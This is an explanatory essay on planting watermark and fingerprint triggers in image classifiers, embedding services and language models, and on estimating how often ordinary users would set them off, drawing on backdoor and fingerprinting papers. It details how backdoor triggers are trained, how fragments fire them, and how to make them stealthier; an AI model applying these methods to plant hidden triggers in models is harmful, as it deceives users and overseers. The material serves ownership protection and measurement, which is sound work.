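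The assumption is now that nobody uses all the words together, and it depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose that each of the five words makes up one word in 10,000 and that they occur independently. A 100-word message contains any given one with probability of about 1%, and all five with probability

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. In a 10,000-word document the probability for each word is about 63%, and for all five it is 0.63⁵, or about one in ten. BERT can't read that much at once, but current language models can. If the model responds to the words wherever they appear, a long children's story about an elephant could set it off. An owner who uses this heuristic should train the model to require the words side by side, with scattered copies as counterexamples.

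Both heuristics did poorly when researchers moved them to models that write text. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted a trigger of each kind in eleven such models, then retrained the models on other data. Afterward, "cf" no longer worked in ten of the models and worked 6% of the time in the other. "Green idea nose" worked 14% to 32% of the time after the same kind of training. Xu and colleagues suspect that a few short words are too little for a model to form a reliable association.

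### Gibberish with one shared answer

Their own method uses much longer triggers. Each of the ten keys contains a scrambled string drawn from classical Chinese, the Japanese names of Pokémon characters and random tokens from the model's vocabulary. In the version for models accessed through an interface, the string appears in a short dialogue with a request to decrypt a message and a hint that it is a "FINGERPRINT". Every key has the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has only 60 examples, made up of the ten keys and five ordinary instructions for each. Marking a model with 13 billion parameters takes less than a minute on one processor.

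For their keys, Xu and colleagues chose strings that seemed unlikely to appear in regular user inputs. Only the full sequence has to be rare, and many of the individual pieces appear in the public datasets that they used for retraining. They retrained four marked models on three datasets each, and ordinary instructions never produced the secret answer in any of the twelve resulting models. Inputs similar to the keys never produced it in eight of those models, but produced it 0.9% of the time in two, 19.6% in another and 35.7% in the last.

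This may be partly because the strings share an answer. If every garbled string in training leads to "hedgehog", a model can get them all right by learning to answer any garbled string with "hedgehog". The ordinary instructions in the training set don't discourage this, because they aren't garbled. Adding some unlisted garbled strings with normal replies would address the problem directly, though it would make the training set slightly larger.

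Later tests found another weakness: a key that users never send can also fail for its owner because of an ordinary system prompt (the host's instructions to the chatbot). Russinovich, Cai and Salem planted ten of these keys in a Llama 3 model, as described in the revised version of their 2024 paper, *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. The keys worked well with no system prompt or with a standard one about being a helpful assistant. When the system prompt asked for courteous answers, the probability of the secret answer fell below 4%.

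### Answers that a hash function picks

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft propose two kinds of trigger. One, the random question, is a string of ten tokens from the model's vocabulary. They recommend it for general-purpose chatbots, which have to accept web addresses and base64, a way of writing files as letters and digits. A host can't easily block gibberish on such a service because legitimate users send text that looks like it, but the resemblance also makes gibberish less distinctive as a trigger.

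For models that serve a particular field, the trigger can be a natural question, meaning one that is sensible but unusual. The model itself writes these questions from randomly chosen topics that the researchers give it. *EverTracer* describes this approach as more natural than the garbled keys of Xu and colleagues. However, nobody counts how often people ask these questions, and users may come up with the same ones as the model. They may also ask about an obscure topic when it turns up in the news.

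The method doesn't let the owner choose the answers. It starts with a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, a hash function turns the question, the full list of questions and the full list of replies into a number that nobody can predict or steer. The remainder after dividing by 256 selects the reply:

reply number = hash(question, all questions, all replies) mod 256.

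Anyone can repeat the hash calculation, and changing one question reassigns the answers to all of them. This is meant to stop someone from passing off another model's recorded replies as a watermark. The probability that all ten answers match the hash by chance is (1/256)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴.

Russinovich and colleagues, however, require only two matches out of ten, which is a much weaker test. They estimate that an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a match per question, so the chance of two or more is about 45 × 0.001² = 0.000045. This makes a false match unlikely when the owner is honest, but someone falsely claiming a model could look for 20 questions that it naturally answers with something on the list. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, each with its own hashes, and about one in 1,500 will produce two matches. The cheat could therefore find over a hundred lists that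 pass the test without querying the model again. Requiring six matches would cut the chance for each list to less than one in a trillion, and a fresh copy that still answers nine in ten correctly would pass easily. Publishing a sealed list in advance, as Adi and colleagues propose, would also prevent this search.

Using a different answer for each string also helps users. The model has to tell the ten strings apart, so it can't learn to answer all gibberish with "hedgehog". And if someone asks a listed question, a reply that opens with "Sure" may be wrong, but it is much less jarring than an unexplained "hedgehog".

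Other parts of the training have opposite effects on how many inputs set off a secret reply. Russinovich and colleagues include rephrased questions with their normal replies, so that a question about Jupiter's weather shouldn't set off a trigger about its atmosphere. They also surround the triggers with two to five random tokens on each side and train the model to respond anyway, which helps the mark survive retraining but deliberately widens the range of inputs that set it off. They report that, under certain system prompts, secret replies sometimes leak into answers to other questions, in fewer than 1% of cases. Even a hundredth of that rate would produce many leaks in a large service.

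Random gibberish questions are more reliable than natural ones, though they are also easier to recognise as tests. Across seven system prompts, including one requiring pirate speech, the random questions kept a success probability above 99%, while the natural ones averaged 82.8%.

### Services where habits differ

| Heuristic | Cost of marking | Data needed | Users don't... | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
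| Added content | Some extra training images | Training data | send this stamp | Logos, date stamps, damaged files |
| Unrelated images | Some extra training images | Training data and outside images | stray off topic | Mistaken uploads |
| Noise | Some extra training images | Training data | send grainy images | Photos in poor light |
| Single picture | 20 to 30 passes over the patches | One picture | send this pattern | Similar textures or overlays |
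| Rare word | One pass, changing only embeddings | A labelled dataset per task | type the word | Surnames, products, abbreviations |
| Word combination | One pass, changing only embeddings | A labelled dataset per task | use all the words together | Long documents |
| Random strings, one answer | Under a minute | 60 examples | send gibberish | Pasted codes, garbled text |
| Chain & Hash, random | 8 minutes to 10 hours | Generated prompts | send similar strings | Pasted codes |
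| Chain & Hash, natural | 8 minutes to 3½ hours | Generated prompts | ask these questions | A topic in the news |

An insurer that accepts photographs of damaged cars will receive some corrupted files. A broken upload can replace part of a picture with a flat block of colour, similar to the white square over part of an image that *SoK* gives as an example of added content. Such errors also tend to repeat. If a bug in a phone app damages every upload in the same place, and one of the resulting images triggers the watermark, thousands of others may do so too. An owner who assumes these errors are independent would badly underestimate the risk of accidental triggering.

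Users of a general chatbot paste in codes, as well as text that their software has opened with the wrong character set, which can turn an ordinary email into a page of unrelated Chinese characters. They then ask what it means, which is similar to asking the assistant to decrypt a message. This text is extremely unlikely to match a listed trigger exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. But it could set off a model that has learned a looser rule, and tests on ordinary written instructions won't reveal this. The owner should also test with the kinds of codes and garbled text that users paste.

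A word that is rare across all users can still be common for a few of them. A surname that 300 people share will be near the bottom of any word count, but those people may sign every message with it. If the owner had picked that surname as the trigger for the review classifier, every complaint they signed with it would count as positive feedback. A new product can cause the same problem on a larger scale if its maker happens to choose the owner's rare word as its name.

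## Scanning data and models for unused regions

An owner can measure which inputs go unused instead of relying on general assumptions about users. A log of real queries is the best source, but owners often have to choose triggers before a model has any users. They then measure something they hope reflects future use, such as the training data, a large collection of text, or the model's own weights.

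### Empty space inside a network

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) searches for gaps in an image classifier's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from an image. Two images that differ in most of their pixels can still have similar activations, and the network then treats them alike. The firing region also depends on which inputs the network treats alike, so it makes sense to look for gaps in the activations.

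To get a trigger set of K images, the owner goes through four steps:

1. The owner fits a distribution to the activations of the training images. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues use a mixture of bell curves, with one cloud of points for each class. During training, an extra term pulls each image towards the centre of its own cloud and away from the others. The "rarely explored" regions are those that only the thin outer tails of the clouds reach.
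2. The owner generates random images and passes each one through the network. If fewer than a set number of training images have activations within a distance ε of the random image's, the owner keeps it. Otherwise, the owner draws another. This continues until there are 20 × K candidates, each with a random label.
3. The owner fine-tunes the network on the candidates and some of the original training data, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, until it gives the secret label for more than 99% of the candidates.
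4. The owner runs the candidates through the marked network and the original unmarked one. A candidate qualifies if the marked network gives its secret label and the unmarked one doesn't. The owner picks K of these at random.

With K = 20, as in the main experiments, the owner trains the network on 400 random images and lists only 20 of them. The other 380 or so remain in the firing region. This hardly matters to users, who don't upload random pixels, and it gives the owner spare triggers in case the listed ones leak.

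Watermarking didn't reduce accuracy in any of the three networks that Darvish Rouhani and colleagues tested. Accuracy rose from 98.54% to 98.59% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.42% to 91.48% in one network and from 78.47% to 81.46% in another.

Only the distance check in step 2 tests whether anyone uses the region, and its result depends heavily on ε, because a small enough ε makes every region look empty. Distances also become less informative as the number of activations grows. In addition, the check compares candidates with training images, which may not resemble what users send. It may add little to the noise heuristic, since random images already look nothing like photographs. It would be more useful to an owner who wanted natural-looking triggers.

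The filter in step 4 protects other developers from false accusations of copying. With ten classes and random labels, the unmarked network will give the secret label for about one candidate in ten by luck, and an innocent competitor's network might too. Once the owner removes those candidates, the unmarked original scores zero on the trigger set. But the filter checks only that one unmarked network, and a competitor's could give different labels. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues therefore queried six other unmarked networks in a separate test, three with the same architecture and three with different ones. None matched often enough to count as a copy.

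### The odds that an innocent model matches

Six networks are too few to establish a low error rate, so the owner also needs a calculation. Suppose an unrelated model picks each answer at random from ten classes. The probability that it matches at least m of 20 secret labels is

P(m or more) = Σ C(20, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to 20,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of 20.

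| Matches out of 20 | Probability for random answers |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 61% |
| 4 or more | 13% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% |
| 7 or more | 0.24% |
| 8 or more | 0.04% |

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues count mismatches instead and want the probability of a false accusation to be below one in a thousand. For 20 triggers, they declare a model a copy if it has fewer than 13 mismatches, or at least eight matches. An unrelated model gets that many matches with a probability of about 0.0004. A copy can therefore lose 12 of its 20 answers to pruning or fine-tuning and still be identified.

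The formula assumes that the model answers at random and that each answer is independent of the others, but real networks don't behave like that. For example, a digit classifier might label nearly every image of random pixels as an 8.

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* that the formula can still hold because the randomness can come from the owner's labels. If the owner draws each label uniformly from ten classes, independently of the suspected model, even a model that always outputs 8 has a one in ten chance of matching each label. They checked this with 36,000 trials per dataset, using secret keys unrelated to the model under test. For 50 triggers on handwritten digits, the expected pass rate under the formula was 0.935% at the more lenient of two thresholds, and 0.925% of the trials passed.

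The last filter in *DeepSigns* slightly violates this condition, because the owner discards labels after seeing the unmarked network's answers. Each remaining label is equally likely to be any of the nine classes that the unmarked network didn't choose. A competitor's model that always agreed with the unmarked network would never match these labels. If it always disagreed, it would match each label with probability one in nine, and its chance of eight or more matches would be about 0.00085, roughly double the original figure but still under one in a thousand.

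If the labels aren't random, the calculation can fail. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, use images that lie close to the boundary between two classes and train the model to label them correctly. They assume that an unmarked model gets each one right with probability one half, which is a poor assumption because good classifiers tend to agree on correct answers. With 100 images, they tolerate up to 42 errors. Some unmarked networks passed this test when the images were only slightly altered, but none did with stronger alterations.

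To estimate how often users would hit a trigger, the owner has to count what people send.

### Counting words when some users must hit the trigger

The simplest way to look for rare triggers in text is to count words. Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) avoided the rarest words when they chose triggers for EmbMarker, the method in *Are You Copying My Model?*. EmbMarker protects services that return an embedding for each text, which customers use to build tools such as spam filters. In an attack called model extraction, a thief sends such a service many texts, collects the embeddings and trains a new model to reproduce them. The copy inherits the watermark only if some of the thief's texts contain triggers, and the rarest words may not appear in them often enough. Since the service can't tell thieves from customers, customers will send triggers too.

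Peng and colleagues count words in WikiText, a collection of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They then pick 20 words at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%, presumably the share of passages that contain the word. The service compares each incoming text with this list and sets a weight

Q = min(number of different trigger words in the text, 4) / 4.

It then returns a blend, rescaled to length 1:

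(1 − Q) × original embedding + Q × secret embedding.

If a text contains one trigger word, the secret embedding gets a quarter of the weight when mixed with the text's original embedding. With four trigger words, it replaces the original completely. To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others with none, then tests whether the first group's embeddings lie closer to the secret one.

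The blend limits the harm from frequent activation. If each trigger word appears in 0.75% of texts, independently of the others, then about 14% of texts contain at least one, but only about one in 70,000 contains four or more. At 100 million texts a day, about 14 million would get a somewhat altered embedding and about 1,400 would get the secret one. Customers seem to tolerate the small changes. In tests on four datasets, a classifier built on marked embeddings was at most 0.21 percentage points less accurate than one built on the originals.

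Peng and colleagues also varied the frequency interval. More common words altered so many embeddings that accuracy fell and the marked ones became easy to pick out on a plot. Rarer words made the mark harder to detect in the copy, because fewer of the thief's texts contained them. A competing method with a single rare trigger did even worse. Peng and colleagues required a p-value below 0.005 to call a service a copy, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than once in 200 times. The rare trigger's p-value was at least 0.09 on all four datasets, while EmbMarker's was below 0.00001. The thief's texts may not have contained the rare word.

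Word frequencies from one collection can be badly wrong for another. Under the assumptions above, the estimate from Wikipedia frequencies is that about 14% of texts contain a trigger word, but Peng and colleagues report about 1% in their experiments on film reviews, news and emails. They acknowledge that the best trigger words depend on what the thief sends, and suggest preparing several lists and choosing one after looking at the suspect's earlier queries.

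Later watermarks use regions of the embedding space as triggers instead of words. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, found that a thief can often remove word-based marks by paraphrasing texts, which can drop the trigger words. *RegionMarker* (2025) divides the embedding space into 2ᵈ regions and picks some at random as triggers, so a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning should usually stay in the same region. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) also splits the space and marks half of it. Owners who choose regions this way no longer rely on rarity, so they need another safeguard against false matches. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) warns that region-based methods can flag innocent services when embeddings lie close together.

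### Rare categories in insurance records

Counting also works for tables. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), Kühlem, Otten and colleagues from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz planted backdoors in models that predict health insurance claims and detect car insurance fraud. They built most of their triggers from less common categories because they expected models to learn a pattern faster when few other records contain it.

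The strong results on the health data don't show that rarity made the triggers work. One trigger combined a rare city and a rare disease value with diabetes. Another combined a disease, a city and a job that were all of medium frequency, and worked about as well. Adding one record with that pattern to about 11,000 others halved the model's predicted claim for the same record.

The fraud data gave better evidence that rarity matters, although the attacks mostly failed. Kühlem and colleagues usually had to add at least 200 copies of a record to a training set of 12,335 before the model changed its answer. For one record, 40 copies were enough to change a neural network's answer. They attributed this largely to the make of car, Mercedes, which appeared only three times in the training data. When they changed the make, the attack became much weaker. Even with the Mercedes, they needed more than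 200 copies before the model reliably misclassified other records with the same pattern.

Three appearances are too few to estimate precisely how often future customers will match. If the records are independent, three in 12,335 is compatible with a true rate from about one in 20,000 to one in 1,400, so an insurer with a million policies might have 50 such cars or 700. The records also date from the mid-1990s, and Mercedes is a common make on German roads. A category can be rare in a table because of where and when someone collected the data. An owner who uses such a category should make it one part of a longer pattern, as Kühlem and colleagues did.

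Preprocessing, which prepares the records for the model, can remove the trigger before the model ever receives it. Kühlem and colleagues give two examples:

- Developers often delete duplicate records. If the trigger consists of 40 identical rows, 39 of them disappear.
- After one-hot encoding, developers may drop columns that hardly correlate with the answer. A column for a city with few customers is a likely candidate, so a trigger that depends on that city would no longer work.

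Preprocessing can also remove a trigger. For their own fraud network, they replaced each make of car with the percentage of fraudulent claims for that make in the training data. The network therefore received a number instead of the word "Mercedes", and it couldn't distinguish between two makes with the same percentage.

A model's owner knows its preprocessing steps, which an attacker usually has to guess, and can run each planned trigger through them to see what reaches the model. Rare values need this check most because developers tend to merge or discard them when cleaning the data.

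### Tokens that a model has barely seen

The model's weights contain traces of what it saw in training, so an owner can look for unused inputs without query logs. In language models, the traces are clearest for single tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token, even if it rarely appears in the second. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens under-trained. Examples include "TheNitrome", part of a username, and what look like pieces of program code, such as "ForCanBeConverted".

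They find these tokens in two ways, depending on how the model stores its embeddings. Many models have separate embeddings for reading a token and for predicting it. If a token never occurs in training, its reading embedding stays small or shrinks towards zero, so the owner can look for the shortest ones. In models that use one embedding for both jobs, training pushes all unused tokens in roughly the same direction. The owner averages the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and computes the cosine distance

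1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

for every token's embedding e. A distance near zero suggests that the model has hardly seen the token.

Land and Bartolo tested these measures on OLMo, whose training data are public, by comparing them with how often each token occurred in that data. The correlation was strong across ten orders of magnitude. They also asked the model to repeat tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They checked nearly the whole vocabulary this way and confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were among the 2% that the scan ranked highest.

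In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the scan to build a watermark. They take the 2% of tokens that look least trained, string together 11 to 15 of them at random as the trigger, and use five more as the secret answer. Training on this one pair takes 6 to 26 minutes.

They also tested whether other gibberish would trigger the secret answer. For each of four models, they drew 500 random strings from the whole vocabulary and formatted them like the method's real trigger. The table gives the share of strings that produced the secret answer, with two alternatives for comparison.

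| Model | Keys of Xu and colleagues | Trigger of any random tokens | Trigger of under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 65.6% | 92.6% | 5.6% |
| Vicuna | 83.4% | Model didn't learn it | 2.8% |
| AmberChat | 24.8% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Gemma | 0% | Model didn't learn it | 0% |

Triggers made of under-trained tokens clearly caused the model to fire on fewer of these strings. The high rates for the keys of Xu and colleagues probably come from their format, since each test string was wrapped in similar dialogue and the model may have learned to respond to that dialogue. But 5.6% is still 28 of the 500 strings, and none of the 500 was a real user's query. Few of the strings resembled the trigger, either. If 2% of the vocabulary is under-trained, a random string of 13 tokens contains only 0.26 under-trained tokens on average. Strings made entirely of other under-trained tokens would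 be a harder test.

The top 2% also includes many adequately trained tokens. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the tokens in that group as under-trained, and for the base 7B Llama 2 model they confirmed only 20 out of 639. An owner could repeat their check and build the trigger from confirmed tokens only, though a set as small as 20 would limit the choice of triggers.

A token that was rare in training can still be common among users. It is in the vocabulary because its string appeared often in the text used to build the tokenizer, so somebody was writing it. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found more under-trained tokens in them than in GPT-2, probably because their training data were less like the text used to build the tokenizer. If a model has learned to respond to any run of unfamiliar tokens, a programmer could trigger it by pasting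 in a file that contains odd identifiers from that text.

### What a clean log proves

Once a service has users, the owner can check the triggers against real queries by running the logged queries through the marked model and counting the secret responses. Searching the logs only for the listed triggers would miss other inputs that also set off the secret response.

Suppose the count is zero. If the accidental activation rate is p, the probability that n independent queries all miss the firing region is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so the owner can take 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence. After a million clean queries, the limit is three in a million. At 100 million queries a day, this still allows

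100,000,000 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 300 activations a day.

| Clean queries | Upper limit on the rate | Activations allowed at 100 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 a day |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 a day |
| 110 billion | 2.7 in 100 billion | 1 a year |

The first row matches the size of the test that *CTCC* ran on Dolly's instructions. The last row would take three years of the service's entire traffic. The true rate may be far below the limit, and almost certainly is for a long random string, but in that case the owner's confidence comes from the argument about random strings, and the log adds very little to it.

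The 3/n limit also requires the owner to choose the trigger before looking at the log, whereas a scan selects inputs because they didn't appear in it. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate phrases, and users send each one an average of five times per million queries. In a log of a million queries, each phrase has a 0.67% chance of not appearing, so about 67 of them will look unused even though they are all more common than the limit of three per million. The owner can avoid this error by choosing triggers with one part of the log and testing them on another. If the same log must be used for both, a stricter limit of ln(10,000 / 0.05) / n, or about 12/n, covers all 10,000 candidates at once. Similarly, the owner can't use the same training images both to find a gap in the data and to prove that it is empty.

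### How much the log has missed

A log can also show how incomplete it is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for this during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next query is one that the log doesn't contain is

number of queries that appear exactly once / total number of queries.

This works because the queries that appear only once in the log are the ones that would have been new if they had arrived last. Their share of the log is therefore a good estimate of how often new queries arrive. If a log of a million queries contains 400,000 that appear once, about 40% of future queries will be new.

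A trigger's absence from such a log is weak evidence that legitimate users rarely send it, because a large part of normal use is absent too. The estimate doesn't give the probability of any particular trigger, though, since the 40% is spread over a vast number of possible inputs, most of which may be far rarer than one in a million.

The estimate also depends on what the owner counts. Nearly every long message to a chatbot is unique, so the estimate for whole messages will be close to 100% and provide almost no information. For single words it may be well under 1%, which makes a missing word more informative. In a table, the owner can count combinations of the fields that make up the trigger.

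Both calculations treat each query as an independent draw, but people resend a question when the answer is poor, and their software may send the same request every hour. In an extreme case, 200,000 people each send their own unique question five times. None of the million queries in the log appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0%, although the next new person will probably ask something new. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when each item in a sequence depends strongly on the one before, the estimate can stay too low however long the sequence gets. In the example above, the owner can correct this by counting each person's identical queries once, which leaves 200,000 queries that each appear once and raises the estimate to 100%.

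The 3/n limit is weaker when many of the queries come from the same people. Suppose a million queries come from 10,000 people who send 100 each, and anyone who uses the trigger uses it every time, like someone who signs every message with the same surname. The log then contains only 10,000 independent observations. Even if the trigger never appears in the log, up to 3 in 10,000 people could be using it. If everyone sends equally many queries, the service could have 30,000 accidental activations a day instead of 300. An owner who has a choice should therefore test one query from each of a million people rather than a million queries from a few thousand.

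## When ordinary inputs set off a rare trigger

The inputs that set off a secret answer can extend far beyond the chosen triggers because training doesn't force the model to learn each trigger's exact text. The model trains on a few triggers with secret answers and many ordinary inputs with ordinary answers, and looser rules often fit all of these examples as well as exact matching does.

If the trigger is an odd phrase, the model may respond to the phrase's oddest word, to any similar-looking text at the end of a message, or to the phrase's topic, in which case a paraphrase also triggers it. The model may also learn the template around the trigger, as probably happened with the decryption dialogue of Xu and colleagues.

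The three-word trigger "green idea nose" shows how much the rule matters. It has six shorter versions: "green", "idea", "nose", "green idea", "green nose" and "idea nose". Suppose every marked training text contains all three words and no ordinary one contains any of them. The table shows four rules the model could then learn. It assumes a service with 100 million messages a day, where each word appears in 1% of messages, independently of the others.

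| The model responds to | Shorter versions that also fire | Share of messages | Activations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | None | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Any two of them | The three pairs | 0.03% | 29,800 |
| "Nose" | "Nose", "green nose", "idea nose" | 1% | 1 million |
| Any one of them | All six | 3% | 2.97 million |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly. The owner can't tell them apart by checking that the full trigger works, yet the last rule causes almost 30,000 times as many accidental activations as the first.

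### Measuring the response to part of a trigger

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, found this problem in attacks that use a whole sentence as the trigger. In their example, a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger is "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Few reviewers would write that exact sentence, but many write something like part of it. The table shows how often a review received the attacker's chosen label after the researchers added all or part of the sentence.

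| Text added to the review | Unmarked model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the whole trigger. The backdoored model still classified 93.41% of ordinary reviews correctly, and the unmarked model 93.46%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

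Yang and colleagues call their measure the false-triggered rate. For a fragment S, it is

FTR(S) = texts that get the secret label once S is added / all texts tested,

where every text tested has some other correct label. The rate for a whole trigger is the average over the fragments that people might plausibly write. For the three fragments above, that comes to about 76%.

They add the fragment to every eligible text instead of looking for texts that already contain it. A test set may include few such texts, even if the fragment is common in everyday writing. The rates would also be hard to compare, because different fragments would be tested on different texts.

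The false-triggered rate covers only inputs that already contain the fragment, and the plain average gives common and rare fragments equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often users would activate the backdoor by accident. It also includes mistakes unrelated to the backdoor. The unmarked model gave the attacker's label to 6% or 7% of these reviews, so an owner should run the same test on an unmarked model and compare.

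To find the cause, Yang and colleagues looked at attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word. In the final layer of the backdoored model, the full trigger sentence received nearly all the weight, and a fragment of it still received a lot. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger's words are present, much like the "any two" rule for the three-word trigger.

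### Training on near-triggers with normal answers

The remedy is to include near-triggers in training and give them normal answers. Yang and colleagues do this for a trigger of n separate words:

1. They train an ordinary classifier.
2. They insert all n words into some texts and change the label to the secret one.
3. For each way of leaving out one word, they insert the other n − 1 into more texts and keep the correct labels.
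4. They train on both groups, changing only the embeddings of the trigger words.

Some of the texts in step 3 must have the secret label as their correct label. If the secret label is "positive" and only negative reviews contain "green idea", the model could learn that "green idea" means negative, which would be a second backdoor.

Training the model to withhold the secret response when any one trigger word is missing also stops shorter fragments from setting it off, if the words' effects add together. Suppose each word adds some amount to a score, and the secret response appears when the score passes a threshold. The full trigger passes, but it fails if any one word is missing, so every word must add a positive amount. Removing more words can then only lower the score further. A five-word trigger has 2⁵ − 2 = 30 shorter versions, and under this assumption the owner needs to train on only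 the five that are missing one word. Real networks don't combine words this neatly, so the owner should still test all 30.

Yang and colleagues report much lower false-triggered rates than earlier attacks, with similar success for the full trigger. Their method seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary text only slightly. Gu and colleagues ran it on five datasets as a comparison for their word-combination watermark. The full trigger worked every time, and accuracy fell by between 0.07 and 0.89 percentage points.

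Gu and colleagues use a variation of the same idea in their word-combination watermark. They insert randomly chosen parts of "green idea nose" into texts with every label and leave the labels unchanged. These parts include single words as well as pairs, so the method doesn't depend on the effects adding up. With a longer trigger, though, random choice may give the model few examples that lack only one word, which are the hardest to tell from the real trigger.

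Xu and colleagues' Instructional Fingerprinting uses only a weak version of this remedy, because the ordinary instructions in its training set don't resemble the garbled keys. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such ordinary examples as a way to limit damage to the model's general abilities.

Near-trigger training protects only against the kinds of variation the owner includes. A model that has learned to ignore "green idea" may still respond to "red idea nose" or to the three words in capitals. If this training teaches the model to ignore the trigger whenever other text comes before it, the trigger may stop working on a service that puts its own instructions before every message. The owner can reduce that risk by also training the model to give the secret answer when the bare trigger follows various system prompts.

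### Why one test found 0% and another 59%

Two groups tested the same kind of English trigger and got very different results. Wang and colleagues' method, FPEdit, plants ten short phrases in capitals, such as "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER", "MODEL OWNER" and "INITIAL RELEASE", each with a secret answer that an unmarked model would be unlikely to give. The answer to "INITIAL RELEASE" is "SPRING". FPEdit uses knowledge editing, which changes a small part of the model's weights to alter one association at a time.

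To check for accidental triggering, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random inputs from Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection of instructions, and sent them to four marked models. None of the models gave a secret answer.

In their study of natural phrases, Li and colleagues built the prompts around the triggers instead. They took all the text, including the answers, from the last 128 entries of a cleaned version of Alpaca, and inserted each trigger phrase at the start, middle or end of each text. This gave 3,030 prompts per position. One of these is a question about why people use the phrase "thinking outside the box", followed by "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER". For another 10,000 prompts, they replaced a word of a trigger with a word from Alpaca, as in "WHY IDENTIFIER". They then repeated everything in lower case.

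The table gives the share of prompts that produced a secret answer, averaged over three models. AlphaEdit and RLEdit are general tools for knowledge editing. Li and colleagues developed MCEdit and used it with code-mixed triggers, which combine words from different languages.

| Prompt | AlphaEdit | FPEdit | RLEdit | MCEdit, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, at the end | 66.9% | 59.3% | 67.9% | 0% |
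| Capitals, in the middle | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Capitals, at the start | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Capitals, one word replaced | 17.3% | 11.1% | 25.8% | 0% |
| Lower case, at the end | 6.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Lower case, in the middle | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Lower case, at the start | 0.03% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Lower case, one word replaced | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

With the English phrases, FPEdit's secret answers appeared about 30 times as often when the phrase came at the end of a text as when it came in the middle. A likely reason is that the edit ties the secret answer to the model's internal state at the end of the trigger. The model starts its reply from a similar state when the trigger comes last, but further text changes that state before the reply begins.

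Standard editing methods encourage this because they train each new fact with many different opening texts before it, so that the fact holds in any context. Wang and colleagues left out this step because the owner will send the trigger by itself, and any broader response would only add unintended matches. Their method had lower rates than AlphaEdit in every row, but 59% is far too high for a phrase that users might type.

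Prompts with replaced words, such as "WHY IDENTIFIER", are not among the ten trigger phrases, yet they produced secret answers 11% to 26% of the time in capitals and only about 1% of the time in lower case. The models seem to have learned capital letters as part of the trigger. Someone who types short searches with caps lock on is therefore more likely to set it off than the owner would guess from the ten phrases.

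The 0% and 59% figures are consistent. If one query in ten million ends with one of the ten phrases in capitals, a random sample of 1,000 queries has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one. The sample would therefore almost certainly show no accidental triggers, even if every such query set off the watermark. By the 3/n rule, seeing no accidents in 1,000 inputs is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 accidents a day at 100 million daily queries. Testing the same inputs on four models hardly improves that limit, because it adds no new inputs.

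The test by Li and colleagues has the opposite gap, since every prompt contains all or part of a trigger phrase. The prompts are also artificial. People don't usually add "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER" after a question, though they might write "give each customer a UNIQUE IDENTIFIER". The model could respond to the phrase more or less often when it is part of a sentence.

An owner can combine the two approaches by sorting queries into groups and adding up

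accidental activation rate ≈ Σ (share of queries in the group) × (firing rate in the group).

A plain text search of the logs gives the first number for each group of near variants, and tests with constructed prompts give the second. Suppose that out of 100 million queries, 50 end with a trigger phrase in capitals and 5,000 end with one in lower case. With FPEdit's rates, the owner should expect

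50 × 0.593 + 5,000 × 0.047 ≈ 30 + 235 = 265

activations. The lower-case phrases cause most of them, although each is much less likely to set off the watermark.

### What the zeros for code-mixed triggers mean

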